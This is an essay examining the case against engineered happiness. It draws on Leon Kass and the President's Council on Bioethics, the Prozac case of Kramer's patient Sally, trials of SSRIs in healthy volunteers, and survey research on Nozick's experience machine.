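# Leon Kass, the President's Council on Bioethics and the Case Against Engineered Happiness

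## Leon Kass, the President's Council and the value of grief

Engineered happiness comes from acting directly on a person's brain or genes rather than from any improvement in their life. Few people object when a doctor uses a drug to treat severe depression. The dispute is about whether healthy people would lose anything worth keeping if a safe drug or genetic alteration could make them cheerful. In "Happy Souls", the fifth chapter of *Beyond Therapy* (2003), the President's Council on Bioethics, a US government advisory body, argued that they might.

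Leon Kass, the Council's chairman, trained as a physician and biochemist. By 2002 he had taught philosophy and literature at the University of Chicago for 28 years without formal training in either, according to First Things' review of his book from that year, *Life, Liberty, and the Defense of Dignity*. His opponents often call him a bioconservative, someone who opposes or distrusts using technology to alter human nature. Many of them are transhumanists, who believe people should be free to use technology to improve human nature.

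### The Council and its report

President George W. Bush created the Council by executive order on 28 November 2001. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Creation of the President's Council on Bioethics* (2001), allowed up to eighteen members from science, medicine, law, philosophy, theology and other fields. Their first duty was to inquire into the "human and moral significance" of new biomedical science, and they could set out competing views instead of agreeing on one. Gilbert Meilaender, a member, explained in The New Atlantis (2010) that a council with these duties was unlikely to produce many policy recommendations and was meant to help the public and its representatives think. The Council disbanded in June 2009.

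*Beyond Therapy* fits that description. It runs to more than 300 pages and makes no policy recommendations, as noted in the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's introduction to it, also titled *Beyond Therapy*. Its four central chapters cover the use of biotechnology to seek better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. In the preface, Kass describes it as an ethical inquiry, not a research report, and warns that not every Council member shares every concern in it.

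Some members' objections went beyond details. Elizabeth Blackburn, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, and Janet Rowley, a geneticist at Chicago, had joined knowing that their support for embryonic stem cell research would put them in a minority. In *Reason as Our Guide*, Blackburn and Rowley (2004) complained that they had not got the revisions they requested to *Beyond Therapy*. In their view, the report made the genetic selection of embryos for intelligence look imminent, misrepresented research on ageing as a quest for immortality, and left readers believing that longer life must reduce fertility. A week before their article appeared, the White House had ended the terms of Blackburn and of William May, an ethicist. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *President's Council on Bioethics* recounts that some 170 researchers signed an open letter protesting Blackburn's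 removal, and that the administration denied politics had played any part. Blackburn and Rowley's published complaints give good reason to read the chapter on ageing with care, but none of them concerns the chapter on happiness.

Kass thinks the Council cannot rest its case on the distinction between therapy, which treats disease, and enhancement, which alters the normal workings of body or mind. The distinction depends on a standard of normal health, and for mood there is hardly one, because mental health shades into peace of mind, then contentment, then happiness. Even a measurable standard can shift. If doctors give growth hormone to short people until they reach average height, people who used to be average become short and have the same claim to treatment. The distinction is also a poor guide to which uses are acceptable. A drug that someone takes merely to satisfy a desire may be harmless,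 while restoring a lost function may be dubious, and Kass gives the example of enabling women to bear children after menopause. Finally, healthy people are still frail and mortal, so they continue to want something better after medicine has made them well.

In a draft for the Council in January 2003, Kass called the distinction between therapy and enhancement "finally unhelpful", though the published report keeps it as a useful shorthand. Either way, he cannot object to a happiness drug simply because the person taking it is well, so he has to explain what a good human life contains that the drug might damage.

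### Happiness, lack and finitude

His explanation starts from Aristotle. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), a lecture published in his own name while the Council was active, Kass identifies happiness with flourishing, an active life lived well. People flourish in loving, working, learning and worshipping, and they usually enjoy these things when they do them well and without hindrance. Kass thinks the enjoyment belongs to the activity, and that nobody, on reflection, wants the enjoyment without it.

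Kass also cares how a mood comes about. A woman who cheers up because a friend has arrived understands why she feels better. If a pill cheers her up, she can look up the chemistry, but it gives her no reason to be glad. Kass admits that alcohol and caffeine work in the same way. He answers that people take them in forms and company that arguably give them a meaning. This is true of wine at a wedding, but less obviously so of coffee at a desk.

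Kass also makes a claim about the source of striving: "To be capable of aspiration, one must know and feel lack." Knowing a lack is different from feeling it. A mathematician may know that she has no proof, and badly want one, without being unhappy about it. If knowing were enough, a drug that lifted her mood would not affect her ambition. Kass's argument therefore depends on people also feeling the lack, and on that feeling being at least somewhat unpleasant. The Council's case is strongest against an extreme example, a drug that would make people pleased with themselves whatever they did. Someone in that state would have no reason to apologise, practise or start again. But this does not show that people need as much discontent as they now have.

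Kass traces lack back to mortality in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, an essay published in *First Things* in May 2001. He argues that the certainty of death does people good in four ways. It keeps them interested, since twenty more years of the same pursuits would not bring twenty more years' worth of pleasure. It makes them serious, because knowing that their days are limited gives them a motive to use them. It deepens their love of beautiful things that will not last, and it makes nobility possible, since only someone with a life to lose can spend it on others. His model is Odysseus, who turns down the nymph Calypso's offer of immortality and chooses hardship, home and an ageing wife. Kass thinks the fear of death conceals a longing for wholeness, wisdom and goodness. No amount of extra life would satisfy that longing, he argues, and a long campaign against death would only distract people from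 it. He allows that the desire to understand may need no outside spur and that the best friendships might go on growing indefinitely. These are large exceptions, since learning and friendship are among the activities in which he thinks happiness consists. Blackburn and Rowley found "no clear reasoning" behind the related claim in *Beyond Therapy* that longer lives would weaken people's determination to contribute. The argument bears on the question of mood because Kass treats grief as he treats death, as something that nearly everyone counts as an evil but on which the best things in life depend.

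### Augustine and the mood-brightener

The Council's main example is Augustine's account of his mother's death in the *Confessions*. He closes her eyes and feels a great sadness rising into tears, which he forces back. The grief returns, and he hides it from the people around him. He is also ashamed of his grief and grieves over it, because he believes that death is part of the natural order and that a man devoted to God should not be so much in the power of human things.

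The Council asks whether Augustine should have taken a mood-brightener if his physician could have offered him one. It uses the term for a drug that lifts a person's mood and outlook, including his view of himself. With the drug, Augustine might still have mourned, but with less misery. He would have had less to hold back and less to reproach himself for, and he might have turned sooner to the religious matters he cared about most, provided the drug did not also dull his longing for them.

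The Council gives no definite answer, but it clearly leans against dulling his grief. It reasons that hysterical, unending sorrow would have been excessive and that cold indifference would have made us doubt his humanity, but that he felt deep sadness at a deeply sad event. Dulling that sadness would have risked giving his mother less significance than she deserved.

Augustine is an odd example to use for this conclusion, because he thought his grief was a fault. By his own standards the drug looks like a help, so the Council has to disagree with him to call his sorrow fitting. He was also already fighting the sorrow by will alone. If it is wrong to weaken a fitting grief, that effort needs defending as much as the pill does. Kass could reply from his account of means that self-command is something Augustine does, for reasons he can state, whereas a drug changes him without his taking part.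 That difference is real, but it is an objection to how the grief would lessen, and it would apply equally to a drug that made him grieve more.

The Council's argument also leaves unclear how much grief is fitting. It rules out hysteria and indifference, but a great deal lies between them. After their mother dies, one daughter may have a bad month and another a bad year without either failing her. If a drug moved Augustine from one point in that range to another, his grief would still be fitting. His example therefore counts against a drug that would have left him unmoved, but much less against one that eased his grief. The Council itself grants that people need some detachment from what touches them most deeply to get through ordinary life.

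### Three claims about grief

"Happy Souls" and Kass's lecture make three claims about grief. The claims are easy to confuse because all three seem to be reasons for the same caution about drugs, but they need different kinds of support.

An emotion is fitting when it suits its object in kind and strength, as fear suits danger and grief suits a death. The Council wants feelings to "jibe with the truth of things", so a bereaved man who felt fine would be making something like a mistake, even if it did him no harm. This is the most distinctive part of the Council's case. Hedonists will reject it from the start, because they think that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go well or badly for the person living it. But even if the Council is right, a feeling can be fitting without being worth having on balance. A surgeon whose father died that morning has every reason to grieve,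 but also an excellent reason to put off grieving until the operation is over.

Under the heading "What Sorrow Teaches, What Discontent Provokes", the Council also argues that people learn from grief and other hardship. It says that hardship often makes people more attentive to the troubles of others and more grateful for ordinary blessings, that anxiety before a big decision makes them prepare, and that shame at bad conduct pushes them to do better. The Council quotes the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who wrote after the death of his son that the valley of suffering breeds despair and bitterness but is also a place where character is made. This argument values grief for its results, so it would no longer be a reason to keep grief if people could get the same results more easily.

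Kass states the remaining claim in one line of the lecture: "If one cannot grieve, one has not loved." The line is about the ability to grieve. A woman whose husband and children all outlive her may never grieve for them, but she has still loved them, because their deaths would have devastated her. A drug that eased one bereavement would leave that ability intact. How serious it would be for a drug or a genetic change to remove the ability depends on how one reads Kass. He may mean that being open to hurt is part of what love is, so that someone who could lose a child without pain never loved the child. Or he may mean that people who stop feeling losses gradually come to care less. The Council leans towards the second reading when it warns that people who insulate themselves may come "to love feebly or to care shallowly". Neither reading settles whether being open to hurt requires misery,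 or whether longing, remembrance and changed plans would be enough.

The Council qualifies its defense of grief. It sees nothing noble in major depression, crippling despair or even protracted grief after the death of a spouse or child, and says that drugs may be the only way to restore a sufferer's chance of living well. It also says that people should not seek out misery for its lessons, just as they should not try to catch a fatal disease in order to face it bravely. A footnote compares psychic pain with bodily pain, saying that doctors are right to relieve pain that serves no purpose, but that a person who could feel no pain at all would be in mortal danger. The Council says it is uneasy about mood-elevating drugs but does not reject them.

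### Do people grow through adversity?

Of the three claims, the one about learning is the easiest to test against evidence. The Council's evidence for it is that people often look back on their worst periods as times when they were, in some ways, at their best. Psychologists call positive change after trauma posttraumatic growth, and many people report it. Wu (2019), in *The prevalence of moderate-to-high posttraumatic growth*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that 52.58% of people had moderate to high growth after a traumatic event. Researchers have paid less attention to growth after bereavement. Andriessen and colleagues (2021), in *Turning personal tragedy into triumph*, found eleven quantitative studies from 2009 to 2019 on growth among people who had lost someone to suicide.

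Researchers usually measure growth by asking people to look back and judge how much they have changed, which most people do badly. Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* reported that some researchers at a conference in May 2022 called the findings "largely illusory" for this reason. A widow who says that loss made her wiser may be right, but she may also be finding a way to live with what happened. The Council's remark about how people look back on their worst periods rests on the same kind of testimony.

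A better method is to follow people over time. In *Does Growth Require Suffering?*, Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann (2018) made the first synthesis of such longitudinal research, covering joyful events as well as painful ones. They asked whether growth after these events is real and whether it requires suffering. If people change for the better as much after a birth or a wedding as after a loss, that would count against the Council's claim by showing that suffering is not especially good at improving people. The Council's modest statement that hardship "often" improves people could still be true, and scales of well-being may not measure the courage and compassion that the Council has in mind.

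These studies also compare events, but a mood-brightener would change how much an event hurts. Testing whether Augustine would have missed a lesson would require comparing mourners with similar losses but different amounts of pain to see who became wiser or kinder.

No such result could show whether grief is fitting. Sorrow would suit the death of a mother even if mourners learned nothing from it, and evidence that they learned a great deal would show only that sorrow is useful. These studies also cannot test the claim about love, because all the participants could, as far as anyone knows, grieve in the ordinary way. We cannot learn from their answers what love would be like without that ability. If openness to hurt is part of the meaning of "love", the question is one for philosophical argument. If Kass means that people who feel less come to care less, evidence could bear on the claim,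 but it would have to come from people whose feelings had been dampened, such as some users of antidepressants.

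## Prozac for people who are not ill

By 2003 about one in eight American adults was taking an SSRI, according to a poll that the President's Council on Bioethics cites. SSRIs, or selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, are the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac. They slow nerve cells' reabsorption of serotonin, a chemical messenger the cells release, which leaves more of it available to neighbouring cells. This happens within hours, but people feel no different for weeks, and in 2003 nobody could explain how the chemical change affected mood. Most users had a diagnosed illness. The Council approved of treating them, but was less sure what to think when the same drugs helped people who were merely shy, gloomy or discontented.

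### Sally and the man on Ecstasy

The Council takes its main example from *Listening to Prozac*, a book by the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. Kramer's patient Sally was 41 and had been timid all her life. Her parents were depressed and inhibited, and an uncle had sexually abused her. She had been stuck in one job for eighteen years and had no lovers or close friends. On Prozac she felt calmer and more confident. She negotiated a promotion, dated several men, fell in love with one and married him. She said the drug had let her true personality emerge, and when her doctor suggested stopping it for a while, she refused.

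The Council considers three accounts of what SSRIs do. They may make people calmer by reducing how strongly they react to things. This fits Sally's case but not the effects of Ecstasy, which also makes more serotonin available but produces bliss and intense affection. Or they may give people a background sense of well-being, so that their mood rarely falls very low. That would explain why the same drugs relieve conditions as different as depression, social phobia and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The third account, Kramer's, is that they can change personality. He thinks Prozac gave Sally the feelings of someone with different genes and a kinder childhood, but left her opinions, mannerisms and memories unchanged. The Council suspects that all three accounts describe the same change. The choice between them still matters, because many people would hesitate to become someone else, though hardly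 anyone objects to becoming calmer.

Many psychiatrists reject Kramer's description and say that patients like Sally have a long-standing illness that the drug relieves. Kramer answers that SSRIs also help people whom nobody had considered ill. Doctors must then either widen the definition of mental illness or admit that they are medicating personality. A shy person who had never been depressed would have been a better example than Sally, who was depressed and desperate by the time she wrote to him.

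The Council contrasts Sally with a young man who takes Ecstasy at a party, tells a young woman that he loves her and asks her to marry him. He means it, and the feeling may be just like the one he will have when he really falls in love. The Council still says his feelings are "neither true nor truly his". Nothing about the woman gave rise to them, and he is not in his right mind. His love is worthless to her because it has so little to do with her, and he might have proposed to anyone nearby. Sally got to know several men and chose one, and she could presumably have stopped loving him if he had turned out to be cruel. Her drug did not disconnect her love from the man she chose, so the comparison counts in her favour.

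### The objections and their replies

The Council agrees that it would be "wrong and unfair" to say that people like Sally live falsely, but it still doubts whether her happiness is fully her own. It imagines her husband wondering whether he would love her if she stopped taking Prozac and became timid and hopeless again, and whether she would love him. But the Council itself supplies a good reply, which is that Sally's happiness came largely from her marriage and her work, and the drug only enabled her to find them. Her husband's questions can also arise without medication. A man whose wife gave up drinking before they met may wonder whether the marriage would survive if she started again, but her sobriety is still her own.

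Sally's statement that she had become her true self is weaker evidence than it looks. In the President's Council on Bioethics' *Happiness and Sadness* (2002), the transcript of a hearing on these drugs, the bioethicist Carl Elliott recalls being struck by patients who said they felt like themselves on Prozac. He later heard similar language from bodybuilders on steroids and people who had had surgery to stop blushing, and concluded that this is how Americans now talk about changing themselves. If he is right, neither such statements nor a patient's fear of losing "the real me", which the Council counts among the reasons for disquiet, can show whether a drug has uncovered a true self or hidden it.

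The Council also worries that people's feelings will no longer depend on what happens to them. Augustine's case concerned a single bereavement, but someone who takes an SSRI for years may respond differently to everything. Elliott borrowed an example from the novelist Walker Percy, in which two men in a New Jersey suburb have equally rewarding jobs and relationships, but one feels at home in the world and the other feels homeless. Percy thought that some situations call for alienation and that the unhappy man might be right about his life, whereas a psychiatrist would say the contented man is better off.

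Percy's example shows that contentment can be a mistake, but not that gloom is usually accurate. People differ greatly in temperament from birth, and the Council compares the effect of an SSRI to the disposition of people who are lucky in their genes and upbringing. Few people would say that those with this disposition live untruthfully. If their feelings suit their lives, so would the feelings of someone who reached the same temperament with a drug. The objection is therefore strong only if SSRIs make people less responsive to events than naturally cheerful people are.

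Drugs that weaken painful memories raise the same worry more sharply. The Council imagines a man who sees a murder and at once takes propranolol, a heart drug that blocks the action of stress hormones. He later remembers the murder without pain and says that it "wasn't so terrible". The Council also describes an experiment in which volunteers took propranolol before hearing a tragic story. They found it as sad as anyone would, but two weeks later they remembered it no better than a dull one. In 2002 Roger Pitman and colleagues published a pilot trial with emergency-room patients, most of whom had been in car accidents. The patients started the drug within six hours and took it for ten more days. After one month they had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress than patients on placebo. By three months the two groups had similar symptoms, though the propranolol group still reacted less strongly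 to reminders of the event. This effect is modest and far from the imagined witness's indifference. It is also doubtful that remembering a murder without pain would make someone judge it less harshly, since a detective may recall dozens of murders calmly and still think them all terrible. The Council has a stronger argument when it says that courts need witnesses who remember clearly.

Another objection is that if doctors treat ordinary unhappiness with the drugs they use for depression, people may come to regard it as an illness. The Council fears that someone who attributes his discontent to brain chemistry will not ask whether he ought to change his life. It accepts that a medical explanation is often an improvement, as it was for epilepsy, which people once blamed on demons. Elliott was more concerned about the manufacturers' financial interest. Doctors prescribe these drugs only for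 recognised disorders, so manufacturers profit when the definitions of disorders widen. In 2000 GlaxoSmithKline spent more than $91 million advertising one SSRI, Paxil, directly to consumers.

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to widen the definition of illness, and much of it comes from the rule that a drug must treat a disorder. Kramer would prefer doctors to say openly that they are replacing one normal personality style with another that is more comfortable or better rewarded. A shy woman could then take Prozac without anyone calling shyness a disease. The Council recommends using mood-brighteners "sparingly, medically", which would limit their use but leave manufacturers with the same reason to widen the definition.

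The Council fears that some people may become so absorbed in their own moods that they neglect their families, neighbours and country. It also fears that others may take the drugs to get ahead, until students and employees feel that they have to. The Council mentions reports that as many as 20 percent of students at elite colleges had used mood-brighteners, although a survey in its notes put current use at just over 4 percent. Sally's story counts against the fear of withdrawal, since Prozac took her out of isolation and into a marriage, but it does not address the fear about competition. A drug could benefit everyone who chose it freely and still harm people who took it only to keep up. That harm would be a reason to protect those who refuse the drug, for instance by forbidding employers to ask about it, but it would not be a reason for Sally to stop taking it.

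Kass's objection that a pill produces a mood without a reason for it also applies to lasting changes of character. He argues that people can understand how practice and praise improve them, but that someone changed by a drug "plays no role at all" in the change. He thinks this is true even if the person chose to take the drug, just as choosing to drink does not make a drinker the agent of what alcohol then does to him.

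But Kass makes an exception that seems to cover Sally. He says that a drug that steadies a surgeon's hands or keeps a pianist's palms dry is not cheating, because the skill does not come from the drug. Prozac likewise removed an obstacle, and Sally did the negotiating and the courting herself, for reasons she could have explained. She could not understand the change in her temperament from the inside, but the same is true of how genes and early childhood gave her the old one. Kass could reply that one unintelligible influence does not justify adding another. He would then need a reason to prefer the temperament she started with, and he admits in the same lecture that we cannot know whether to keep something merely from the fact that nature gave it to us.

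### What SSRIs do to healthy people

The Council expresses unease about these drugs but does not reject them. It says that whether the harms will follow is an empirical question for future research. Researchers have since tested SSRIs on healthy volunteers, and their results are relevant to some of the Council's predictions.

The Council cites a trial by Knutson and colleagues (1998) to support the idea that the drugs brighten a healthy person's mood. Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012) summarise the trial in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*. For four weeks, 26 healthy people took paroxetine, the SSRI sold as Paxil, and 25 took a placebo. Those on the drug became more sociable and had fewer negative feelings.

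Knorr and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they randomly assigned 80 healthy people, each with a parent or sibling who had suffered major depression, to four weeks of placebo or 10 milligrams a day of escitalopram, another SSRI. They expected the drug to reduce neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable, but it had no significant effect on either of two neuroticism scales or on symptoms of depression. The drug group became slightly more agreeable, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of traits they had tested. The result for depression is hard to interpret because the typical participant had almost no symptoms to begin with, and a scale that counts symptoms cannot show whether a contented person has become more cheerful.

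Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, used twice that dose. They gave escitalopram to 32 healthy volunteers and a placebo to 34, for 26 days on average. The volunteers filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety, personality and other matters. The only significant difference between the two groups' answers was that people on the drug reported more difficulty reaching orgasm. Only 53 percent of the people on escitalopram guessed they were taking it, which would be surprising if it had made them noticeably happier.

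On this evidence, a few weeks on an SSRI does little or nothing to brighten a healthy person's mood, but it may make people easier to get along with. *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* reports that healthy volunteers who took the SSRI citalopram cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Their mood did not change. These results do not rule out transformations like Sally's, since an average can hide a few people who respond strongly, and some changes may take longer than a month. But they do not support the picture of healthy people using SSRIs to withdraw into private contentment.

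There is more support for the worry that feelings will stop responding to events. Some patients on SSRIs report emotional blunting, in which both pleasant and unpleasant feelings weaken. Langley and colleagues found a possible counterpart in healthy people. In one task, volunteers learned by trial and error which choice was usually rewarded, though the feedback was sometimes misleading and the better choice later changed. People taking escitalopram made about as many mistakes as the other group. But when the researchers fitted a mathematical model to the sequence of choices, they found that past rewards and punishments had less influence on people taking the drug. The size of the difference was uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 0.40 to 5.29 on the model's scale. In a second task, people on the drug were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded.

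A third task from the same trial did not reproduce the finding. In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025) had 64 volunteers choose between pictures that won or lost them money. The drug did not reduce overall sensitivity to reward and punishment. In the trials with losses, people on escitalopram learned more slowly from punishment, but the 90 percent interval for that difference only just excluded zero, and they chose correctly as often as the placebo group. If the effect is real, it resembles what the Council feared when it compared psychic pain to the pain that makes us pull a hand off a hot stove. But learning slightly more slowly from losing money is much less serious than no longer learning from shame or regret. Both papers also measured choices, which can change without people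 feeling less.

The Council also predicted that some users would become apathetic and too easily satisfied. An experiment on physical effort points the other way. *A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost* reports that 58 healthy people took either escitalopram or a placebo for eight weeks and were then paid according to how hard they squeezed a handgrip. Those on the drug squeezed harder and earned more. Based on their model, the researchers attributed this to effort seeming less of a burden, not to greater interest in the money. The task is a poor measure of the aspirations Kass has in mind, but apathy would be expected to reduce effort on it.

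Evidence on empathy bears on whether people who feel less come to care less. The Council thought SSRIs did not "impart or remove empathy". *Antidepressant treatment, not depression, leads to reductions in behavioral and neural responses* (Rütgen, Pletti and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers showed videos of people apparently in pain to 29 patients with depression, before and after three months of antidepressants, and to 35 untreated healthy people. Before treatment, the two groups responded alike. Afterwards, the patients found the videos less unpleasant to watch, though they judged the other person's pain to be as bad as before. Electric shocks to their own hands hurt as much as before, so the drugs had not dulled all unpleasant experience.

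These were patients, however, and the study had no placebo group. Thirteen of them switched from escitalopram to venlafaxine, a related drug that also acts on noradrenaline. The patients whose depression improved most also had the largest falls in distress at the videos, so recovery itself may explain part of the change. *Downsides to the empathic brain*, a review of research on empathy in depression, calls the interpretation preliminary because the data are correlational. Being less upset by someone's pain is also different from caring less about them, and a nurse who is not overwhelmed may be more useful to a patient. Rütgen and colleagues also gave their patients a questionnaire on concern for other people, and the scores did not fall over the three months.

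## Nozick's experience machine and the happiness pill

No SSRI has made healthy volunteers blissful, so trials of existing drugs cannot settle whether bliss would be worth having. Philosophers usually approach that question through an imaginary device. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) supposes that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you were actually floating in a tank. You would choose two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two. Inside, you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay outside to look after them.

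Nozick expects readers to refuse, and he gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not only to have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in the tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide". Finally, the machine confines people to a human-made world, while many want contact with something deeper.

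He thinks this last wish explains why people argue so fiercely about psychoactive drugs. Some regard the drugs as "mere local experience machines", and others as a way to reach a deeper reality. Both camps may therefore value contact with reality and disagree only about whether drugs provide it, a question Nozick leaves open.

He also imagines machines to make up for what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you wanted to be, as long as you remained yourself. A result machine would produce any effect in the world that you could have produced. He finds "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about all these machines.

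In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick allows that a short spell in the machine might be harmless or even useful, and objects only to spending a whole life in it. He also describes a man who is happy because he believes that critics admire his art and that his wife and children love him, when all of them are pretending. Few parents would wish such a life for a child. Nozick concludes that people want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to". In 2003 the Council similarly argued that feelings should fit the life a person actually leads.

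### The argument against hedonism

Philosophers have used the machine mainly against hedonism about well-being. The argument has five steps:

1. A person would have more pleasure in the machine than in an ordinary life.
2. When told to ignore their duties to others, the vast majority of reasonable people still say they prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
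4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality is good for them, apart from any pleasure it brings.
5. According to hedonism, only pleasure and the absence of pain are good for a person in themselves, so hedonism is false.

Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, give the second and third steps in similar terms. The fourth step follows Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

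Two philosophers, Bramble and Belshaw, question the first step. Bramble suggests that a machine able to make you forget you had entered it might replace your consciousness with someone else's. Belshaw points out that an ordinary person would find it odd to suddenly rival Proust, so the machine would have to alter her mind deeply to convince her. If she did not survive the alteration, she could not enjoy the pleasure. Buscicchi answers that Nozick means us to assume that the same person survives.

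Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, disputes the second step with surveys in which many people choose the machine. Adam Kolber and Felipe De Brigard dispute the third, arguing that people who refuse may simply dislike change. Matthew Silverstein also disputes the third step, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay outside the machine. But most people say they would give up pleasure for reality, so Silverstein has to claim that they are pursuing pleasure without knowing it, and there is little evidence for that.

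The fourth step infers what is good for people from what they value. But most people value wealth, and someone who does not care about it is not making a mistake. Nozick replies that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters. A hedonist can deny this, so the argument gives hedonists a reason to doubt their view but does not prove it false.

Nozick's argument matters to the dispute about engineered happiness because it challenges hedonism, which offers the simplest reply to Kass. According to hedonism, a safe drug that makes someone feel better makes her life better, whether or not her feelings fit the facts. If hedonism is false, that reply fails, but it doesn't follow that the drug is bad for her. Someone can value reality, love and achievement for their own sake and still think that more pleasure would improve a life that already contains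 them.

### Baseball, Mozart and the pill

"Happy Souls" and Kass's lecture both use an argument similar to Nozick's, though neither names him. Kass says that even "the most doctrinaire hedonist" does not want the pleasure of playing baseball without swinging the bat or catching the ball, and that a music lover would not be satisfied with a pill that gave her the pleasure of listening to Mozart without the music. The President's Council on Bioethics adds the example of feeling satisfied at having learned something without knowing anything. These examples support Kass's view that happiness lies in activity, and they match Nozick's first reason for staying out of the tank.

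However, the pill is a weaker test of hedonism than the machine. Someone who takes Kass's Mozart pill hears no music, so a hedonist can say that she misses a richer pleasure. Nozick's machine would give her the full experience of the music and leave out only the orchestra, and many music lovers already listen happily to recordings. Baseball is a better example for Kass, because a man in Nozick's tank has no team and never hit the home run he vividly remembers.

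Both examples also differ from the drugs that worry the Council. The experience machine replaces the world, but a drug may leave a person acting in it. Sally really did negotiate her promotion and marry. Her case is closer to Nozick's transformation machine, because on Kramer's account Prozac changed what sort of person she was but left her to live her own life. Nozick says nobody would use the transformation machine and then plug into the experience machine, but he gives no separate argument against using the transformation machine and then returning to ordinary life.

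The Council recognises a difference between SSRIs and soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Soma, it says, "completely severs feeling from living", whereas SSRIs do not, and they probably restore the connection in many patients. The experience machine is therefore a good model for soma but a poor one for Prozac.

In *The Experience Machine and Psychiatric Drugs*, published in Philosophy Now, Asplund and Gustavsson doubt that Nozick's comparison between drugs and the machine holds for psychiatric medicine. They consider the view that a man called Tony experienced the world wrongly in March and, thanks to medication, rightly in May. On that view, the drug put him in touch with reality instead of helping him escape it. Their point is most convincing when the drug treats an illness. A depressed man who believes that his children would be better off without him is wrong, and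 a drug that frees him from the belief improves his contact with the world, but a healthy man who takes a drug to feel even better about his children may have had no mistake to correct.

### Would people plug in?

Nozick relied on his readers' reactions and did no survey. In 2012, Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students. He reports in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013) that 66 of them, or 84 percent, chose reality. That result supports Nozick, but the 13 students who would have plugged in show that Kass overstates his case when he says that nobody wants pleasure without the activity.

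Many of those who refused had reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of them did not accept part of the scenario and worried, for example, that the machine would break down. Others mentioned responsibilities to their families, and some thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. None of these reasons shows that reality matters for its own sake.

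De Brigard tried to find out whether people who reject the machine are only refusing change. In a study published in 2010, he reversed Nozick's question, as Kolber had suggested in 1994, and told students that they were already in the machine. In the scenario, as the Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses arrives one Saturday morning, explains that your life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to leave. Among students who learned nothing about their real lives, 46 percent said they would stay. The figure was 87 percent among those told that they were really in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and 50 percent among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Each group had only about 24 students, so the difference between the unknown life and the one in Monaco is about one person.

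De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord define as an inappropriate preference for things to stay the same. If he is right, people keep whatever life they have, and their refusal to enter Nozick's tank is weak evidence that they value reality. But about half the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave De Brigard's machine, and nearly all would have stayed if they cared only about keeping things as they were. They gave up everything familiar for a reality that nobody had promised would be pleasant. This suggests that people are drawn to reality to some extent, though the students may also have been curious.

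Wanting to keep one's present life is also not obviously irrational. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she thinks she knows. Basil Smith, another critic of these experiments, argued in 2011 that people were reasonably holding on to things they valued, such as their relationships. De Brigard has continued to defend the psychological explanation. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds aversion to risk as a possible cause and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

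Weijers designed a scenario that favoured neither side. In it, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. Students had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 percent chose the machine. Weijers concluded that the thought experiment, with most distortions removed, gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

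Weijers altered several things at once, so the change from 16 percent in Nozick's scenario to 55 percent in this one can't be attributed to status quo bias alone. His earlier experiment, in 2011, comes closer to isolating the bias. When students considered a stranger who had only been offered a place in the machine, 48 percent of 93 thought he should accept. When the stranger had already spent half his life there, 60 percent of 124 thought so. The twelve-point difference is borderline statistically significant. Choosing for a stranger may weaken the bias, so the full effect could be larger. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tentatively put it at 25 percent and suggested that most of this might come from a wish to keep existing relationships.

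In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) offered American adults recruited online a machine that would give them simulated versions of their favourite people. Of 140 people, 42 percent thought it best for them to accept. Another 101 people read the same offer but were also told that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Of these, 68 percent would accept. Weijers infers that people matter more to us than reality does. The result is awkward for Kass as well as for Nozick, because most of the second group preferred copies of the people they loved to a real life without them. But they had already lost the real people, so they were not choosing between a real friend and a simulated one. Weijers also found that people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more willing to plug in, though he tested many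 possible influences without correcting for their number.

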